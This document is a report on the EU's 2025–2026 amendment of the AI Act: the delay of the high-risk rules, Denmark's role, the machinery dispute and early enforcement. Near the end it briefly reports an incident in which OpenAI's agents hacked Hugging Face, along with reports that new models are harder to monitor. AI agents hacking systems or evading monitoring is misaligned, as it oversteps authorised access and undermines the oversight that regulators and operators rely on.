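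Generative AI systems must mark their output so that software can detect it as artificial. This duty would still start on 2 August 2026 for new systems, but systems already on the market would have until 2 February 2027. The Commission did not propose to postpone the duties of general-purpose model providers. Armangau reports in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* that CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed the delay but regretted that the Commission had not raised the computing threshold for models with systemic risk.

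The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment. It called the amendments technical and wrote that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's chamber of labour, objected in *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) that the Commission was using a fast procedure meant for technical amendments to make far-reaching changes. The objection has force, because there was a real choice between a flexible and a fixed date, which Denmark soon put to the other governments.

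### The first meetings in the Council

The Council received two proposals, one on AI and one on data, privacy and cybersecurity. They went to the Antici Group (Simplification), a working group of national officials that was already handling the earlier omnibus packages. The Council of the EU's agenda, *Meeting of the Antici Group (Simplification)* (2025), lists a presentation by the Commission on 21 November, two days after the proposals were published. According to the Council's next agenda, the group was to begin examining both texts on 1 December.

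The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus and Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2025) compiles written comments from 14 countries, including Germany, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands. The comments were due by 5 December. A register entry of the Austrian Parliament (2025) shows that Latvia and France sent theirs within the next few days. Denmark is not on either list. It had stated its national position in October and was now running the discussion.

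The EU's telecommunications ministers met on 5 December, but Denmark did not ask them to negotiate the delay. Its background note, *Simplification and digitalisation* (Council of the EU, 2025), says the omnibus would go to the General Affairs Council, which is mostly made up of ministers for European affairs. Denmark's two questions for the debate were about a later review of all EU digital law and better enforcement. The note also calls for "realistic and feasible deadlines" and timely standards, which is Denmark's argument about the AI Act in general terms.

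The ministers welcomed the omnibus and wanted less burden on business, but warned against deregulation and against weakening data protection and fundamental rights, according to the Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 5 December 2025* (2025). Tar (2025) reported in *EU digital simplification package needs to lead to clearer rules, ministers urge* that concerns about the AI Act persisted. The ministers received simplification in general warmly, but the debate did not establish how many countries supported the Commission's dates.

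### Denmark's paper for 15 December

After 1 December, Denmark separated the two proposals. The Council of the EU scheduled the data proposal for 12 December and the Council of the EU the AI proposal for 15 December, after a presentation of six environmental proposals. Denmark's discussion paper for the second meeting, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (part on AI)* (2025), contains four questions:

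| Subject | What Denmark asked | Options offered |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Is an extension of the timelines necessary? | None listed |
| Mechanism | How should the new dates work? | The Commission's mechanism; the same with a stronger role for member states or the AI Board; dates that do not depend on support measures; another solution |
| Length | How long should the extension be? | As proposed; longer; shorter; another solution |
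| Two groups | Should Annex I and Annex III systems have different dates? | None listed |

The mechanism was the most important choice. Under the Commission's version, governments would have had no vote on whether the support measures were adequate. The Commission said it would only be confirming a fact, because the law itself would set the periods and the backstops. But the confirmation could have brought the rules forward by a year or more, so governments had reason to want a say. A stronger role for the AI Board would have given them one but left companies just as unsure of the date. Only the third option, fixed dates, would have removed the uncertainty. It was also closest to the plain extension Denmark had requested in October, and the Council and Parliament eventually chose it. But Denmark did not recommend it in the paper, and governments could also ask for a shorter delay or no delay.

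Denmark was much less neutral about speed. It wrote that it was "of utmost importance to move as fast as possible" on the timelines, citing the wishes of the Commission, member states and European companies. It did not mention the consumer groups and other organisations that opposed a delay. Denmark acknowledged that governments were probably still analysing the proposal and consulting their parliaments, but it wanted a first exchange of views. The paper is dated 10 December, which left governments five days to prepare for that exchange.

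The calendar explains both the haste and the decision to take the AI proposal first. By 15 December the Council and Parliament had less than eight months to agree on a postponement before the high-risk rules were due to start. Most of the data proposal would amend rules that already applied, so a slower negotiation would leave those rules in place. A chair with no view on the merits might well have chosen the same order, though it also suited Denmark's national position.

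Denmark did not draft a compromise text. After the meeting, its presidency had 16 days left, including Christmas, and it had only just asked the governments what they wanted. According to the paper, their answers were to help Cyprus, the next presidency, prepare the first compromise. Bulgaria, for example, replied in writing that an extension was necessary (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)*, 2025). Cyprus circulated a note on 18 December, before its term had begun (Austrian Parliament, *Note by the incoming Cyprus Presidency on the proposal on Omnibus VII*, 2025). The first compromise text was ready for the group's meeting of 30 January 2026 (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII*, 2026).

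## 2026: the Council and Parliament settle the delay, and Denmark opposes wider exemptions

Cyprus took over the Council presidency from Denmark on 1 January 2026. Within a month, it had dropped the Commission's flexible starting date, the subject of the most important question in Denmark's December paper.

### Fixed dates replace the flexible one

Cyprus's first compromise text, written for the meeting of 30 January, set the high-risk rules to start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The Commission had proposed these dates as backstops, the latest the rules could start, but the text made them the only start dates. The Council of the EU's accompanying explanatory note gives "legal certainty and predictability for the market" as the reason. The change gave companies certainty and the longest delay on offer, but it removed the chance that the people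 the Act protects would benefit from an earlier start.

The Commission had wanted to drop providers' duty to register systems they had judged not to be high-risk. The same text restored that duty, though providers would have to submit less information than before. According to Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI*, the governments' written reactions confirmed that the Council was moving towards a stricter version than the Commission's.

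Denmark gave its view in late February, in comments on Cyprus's second text. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) compiles replies from 21 countries. Denmark agreed with "definitive deadlines" and wanted a targeted extension to remain the main aim of the law. Ireland, Estonia and Sweden also supported fixed dates. Germany did too, but preferred a 12-month delay for both groups, which would have started the Annex III rules in August 2027. Austria still wanted the requirements to apply as planned, with only the penalties delayed, so that authorities could guide companies in the meantime. Firms would not have faced fines during that period, but they would have been legally bound by requirements they might not know how to meet.

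Denmark's one objection concerned the Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The Act had required the Commission to publish them by 2 February 2026, but the Commission missed that date. Because this duty is in the part of the Act that the new law would postpone, Denmark feared that the deadline would move too. Companies could then have received the guidelines on the day they had to comply, so Denmark asked for them at least six months earlier.

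Cyprus's next text, the third compromise, moves the deadline for guidance on monitoring products after sale from December to September 2027. The Council of the EU's note on the text, dated 6 March, lists this change but no new deadline for the guidelines on classification.

The member states' ambassadors approved the Council's negotiating position on 13 March. Parliament adopted its own on 26 March (Members' Research Service, 2026) by 569 votes to 45 (Conventus Law). Both positions contained the same two fixed dates, as the law firm A&O Shearman noted in April. Most governments had thus answered Denmark's December questions: they wanted the longest extension the Commission's backstops allowed, with fixed and separate dates for the two groups. The postponement was by then hardly in dispute.

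### Moving product laws from Section A to Section B

Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. Section A contains 12 laws, including those on machinery, toys, lifts, medical devices and radio equipment. If a product under one of these laws contains high-risk AI, its manufacturer must meet the AI Act's requirements as well as those of the product law. Section B covers products such as aircraft and cars. The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to these products only indirectly. The Commission must take the requirements into account when it writes further rules under the product laws.

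For example, an industrial robot might use AI to detect people and stop before it hits them. Under Section A, its manufacturer must follow both the EU's Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's rules, such as those on data quality, logging and human oversight. If lawmakers moved machinery to Section B, the manufacturer would have to follow only the Machinery Regulation until the Commission wrote the AI requirements into machinery law.

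Parliament wanted to move all 12 laws. According to Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules*, the centre-right European People's Party had called for a lighter regime for every industrial sector, and the liberal Renew group had called for broad exemptions for industrial AI. Governments were also unhappy with the overlap. In February, ten of them, including Germany, France, Italy, Poland and Spain, had asked the EU to clarify how the Act fits with machinery law. Spain still became one of the strongest opponents of Parliament's solution.

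### The non-paper by Denmark, Slovenia and Spain

Denmark joined that opposition in *Simplification Without Deregulation*, an informal position paper with Slovenia and Spain. The three governments argued that moving the laws to Section B would reduce protection, because that section does not reproduce many of the Act's duties. They listed quality management, the duties of importers and authorised representatives, registration, transparency, incident reporting and monitoring after sale. Most of the list is sound, but registration doesn't belong on it, because Article 49 requires registration for Annex III systems and this dispute was about Annex I products.

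The three governments also argued that the two sections reflect different kinds of supervision. In civil aviation, a Section B field, a public authority typically must authorise a product before it goes on the market. Section A laws mostly rely on certification against harmonised standards and leave full legal responsibility with the company. Moving lifts or toys to Section B would remove the AI Act's duties without adding aviation-style authorisation in their place.

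Third, they argued that if each product law had its own AI requirements, each would need its own standards, with a separate request and timetable. CEN and CENELEC were writing general AI standards that a provider in any sector could use. Lawmakers were postponing the Act because those standards were late, and separate requirements risked making them wait for several sets.

The signatories also objected to a broad "lex specialis" clause, named after the principle that a specific law takes precedence over a general one. Under the clause, a company would have met an AI Act requirement if a product law pursued "the same objectives". The three governments replied that two laws can both aim at product safety and still require very different things. Without a clear test of equivalence, companies could look for the least demanding route, and authorities in different countries could disagree about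 whether it was enough.

To illustrate this, they compared the quality management rules in the Machinery Regulation with those in Article 17 of the AI Act:

| Subject | Machinery Regulation | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Stage covered | Manufacturing | Development of the AI system |
| Data | Not specified | Managed throughout its life cycle |
| Risk management | A general principle, separate from quality management | Part of quality management |
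| After sale | A register of complaints | A monitoring system tied to quality management |
| Incidents | Immediate corrective action | Procedures for reporting serious incidents |

The comparison supports the signatories' point about quality management, especially on data. A robot's braking system can be built perfectly and still fail to recognise a person in a wheelchair because the training images included no wheelchair users. The signatories said the comparison would also cover human oversight and deliberate attacks on AI systems, but it has no entry on either. Their claim that no sectoral law was designed for AI problems is overstated, because the Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, has specific rules for safety components that use machine learning.

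As alternatives, the three governments proposed small amendments where the laws duplicate each other, a single application and assessment under both laws, and joint guidelines. They also wanted "bridge standards", which would set out when a product needs to meet AI Act requirements on top of its sector's rules, and would combine the tests for both.

Denmark's position fits poorly with its October 2025 request to exempt companies from assessing effects on fundamental rights. Denmark argued then that the duty overlapped with the GDPR. Under the non-paper's test, overlapping aims do not justify an exemption, and Denmark would have had to show that the GDPR requires the same checks.

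### Its date and its authors

The non-paper has no date and names no minister. Its signatories refer to the Council's mandate, so they probably wrote it after 13 March 2026. They most likely wrote it before 17 April, when Cyprus offered governments an option on bridge standards in almost the same words and said that its compromise package drew on suggestions from some delegations.

Spain seems to have been the main author. The Dutch state secretary for the digital economy told the upper house of parliament in a letter of 8 May, *Digitaal pakket van de Europese Commissie* (Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken, 2026), that the Netherlands had co-signed a non-paper drafted by Spain against the same transfer. The Netherlands is not among the three signatories, so it may have joined a later version.

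Christina Egelund was the minister responsible when Denmark sent its February comments. She had become acting minister for digital affairs on 20 January, while Caroline Stage Olsen was on maternity leave, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *The minister*. *New government*, an article in Aarhus University's newspaper Omnibus, reports that she took over the portfolio permanently in the government formed in June. Whether she took a personal interest in the non-paper is unknown. Both ministers are Moderates, and the change of minister is not needed to explain Denmark's position, since a government can want more time for rules without wanting them to cover fewer products.

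### The case for relying on product law

In *Industrielle KI im KI-Omnibus* (2026), the German electrical and digital industry association ZVEI set out the main practical complaint, that manufacturers of products such as industrial robots would have to satisfy two sets of rules and go through a costly double check. ZVEI wanted to put the AI requirements into product safety law, where manufacturers already have established procedures. DIGITALEUROPE pointed out that the Commission itself had proposed moving medical devices to Section B in a separate reform. It wanted the same for comparable sectors.

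Chancellor Friedrich Merz backed German industry, promising at the Hannover trade fair to free industrial AI from the Act's "restrictive framework", according to Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026). But his government asked for less than Parliament did. On 30 April its state secretary for digital affairs, Markus Richter, recommended moving only industrial regulation out of Section A, according to Agence Europe's *AI omnibus*.

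In a question-and-answer paper, DIGITALEUROPE (2026) rejected the charge that the transfer was a "sector exit". The charge drew on an analysis by TÜV AI.Lab, which belongs to Germany's product testing companies. It found that 11 of the 12 Section A laws contain no AI-specific requirements. Testing companies earn money from checks, so they are not neutral, but anyone can verify the finding by reading the laws. The finding is hard to answer because a manufacturer can only have to prove the same thing twice if both the AI Act and the sector's law require it, and for most of these products the sector's law did not yet require anything specific to AI.

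Industry's case was therefore strongest for machinery, where the product law already covered machine learning, and weaker for toys or lifts. The transfer would also have taken effect before the Commission had written the replacement requirements, and nobody could say how long that would take. Some supporters also had doubts about a partial solution. VDMA, the association of German machine builders, wanted machinery in Section B but preferred the original rules to a complicated compromise.

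### Failed talks in April and a deal in May

By mid-April, Parliament's and the Council's negotiators had agreed on most of the text. In the Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), Cyprus told the ambassadors that there was "no support in the Council" for moving all of Section A. It instead offered Parliament a package under which the Commission could limit the AI Act's application where a product law had similar AI-specific requirements, a narrower definition of "safety component" would make fewer systems high-risk, and guidelines would explain how to combine procedures. Cyprus also asked governments how much further they would go. The last and most far-reaching option it listed was to move some laws, "for example the Machinery Regulation".

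EU governments largely opposed putting AI rules into sectoral laws but were flexible about which systems count as high-risk, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU countries take position on AI Act changes ahead of crunch-time negotiation*. The talks of 28 April lasted 12 hours and ended without agreement in the early morning, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*.

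Both sides had already agreed on the new dates, but those dates were in the same law as the disputed transfer. Without a deal, the Annex III rules would have started to apply on 2 August, so a dispute about machines and medical devices could have prevented the delay for hiring software. The deadline put pressure on both institutions, and particularly on governments like Denmark's that wanted the delay but opposed the transfer.

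In early May, Agence Europe listed Spain, Denmark, Austria, the Netherlands, Slovenia, Slovakia and Hungary as opponents. Together they have a little over a fifth of the EU's population, too little to block a law that every other government supports. The Dutch state secretary for economic affairs said the balance in the Council shifted quickly before the ambassadors met on 6 May, under pressure from countries that wanted the machinery law moved. The Netherlands did not object to moving this one law, partly because August was so close. Council and Parliament negotiators met again the same day and had a deal by 7 May.

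The deal moved the Machinery Regulation to Section B and left the other 11 laws in Section A. Denmark, Slovenia and Spain got most of what they wanted, but not for the Machinery Regulation, which they had used as their example. Lawmakers added a safeguard that obliges the Commission to set AI-related health and safety requirements for machinery in a delegated act, a form of secondary law that it adopts itself. How much weaker the protections for machinery become depends on what the Commission puts in that act.

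Industry called the machinery change one of its key proposals. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), which had led a joint letter from more than 50 associations, still warned that overlapping rules would hold back AI in European industry. Dansk Industri, Denmark's main business organisation, welcomed the deal with reservations in *EU's digitale omnibus om kunstig intelligens*, seeing it as a sign that the EU was willing to change rules that hinder innovation.

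### The law as adopted

Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council adopted it on 29 June at a meeting of employment and social affairs ministers in Luxembourg, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026). Denmark's vote is unconfirmed. Belgium was the only member state with a statement in the Council of the EU's *Adoption of the legislative act* (2026), but the lack of a Danish statement doesn't show how Denmark voted.

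Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III rules would have begun.

| Rules | Original start | Commission's proposal | Final start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 | Flexible, 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I systems | 2 August 2027 | Flexible, 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
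| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on sexual deepfake tools | None | None | 2 December 2026 |

The ban covers AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent or material showing child sexual abuse. It was not in the Commission's proposal. Spain had proposed a new prohibition in the Council, and the idea gained support after users of the chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of women and minors on a huge scale. In February Finland had warned that adding prohibitions could delay the whole law, but Belgium later made the ban a condition of its support. The shorter grace period for marking content was also a compromise. Parliament had wanted it to end in early November. Poland had called the issue a red line and preferred to keep the August date, but suggested early November as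 a possible compromise.

For the products that stay in Section A, the law requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where product law already gives "an equivalent or higher level of protection", so that certain AI Act requirements can be limited. That test is stricter than "the same objectives" and much closer to what Denmark, Slovenia and Spain had asked for. The Commission must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how the two sets of rules fit together.

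In a statement for the Council's minutes, the Commission said it was "deeply concerned" about both deadlines. It feared the first would turn a continuing review into a one-off exercise, even though product laws will keep changing. It considered the second, a full year before the rules apply, too early for reliable guidance. But early guidance helps companies, and Denmark had asked for it in February.

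### The position in December 2026

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The original bans and the duties of general-purpose model providers already apply. Transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026, followed by the deepfake ban and the marking duty for older systems on 2 December.

The Commission is preparing for the start of the high-risk rules. In November it published a draft template for the fundamental rights assessments that certain users of Annex III systems will have to make from 2 December 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

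The rules for general-purpose models were never postponed, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

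The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, describes supervision before August as very cooperative. He takes the requests as a sign that the Office now expects companies to have their documentation ready.

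The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Uuk's November newsletter, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Requests for information are the Commission's mildest tool, and some critics want it to move faster. Three civil society organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) had already reported criticism of the pace and funding of enforcement.

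No government appears to be asking for a further delay to the high-risk rules. But the argument for one could return in 2027, because the standards for the AI systems themselves were still unfinished in October 2026.
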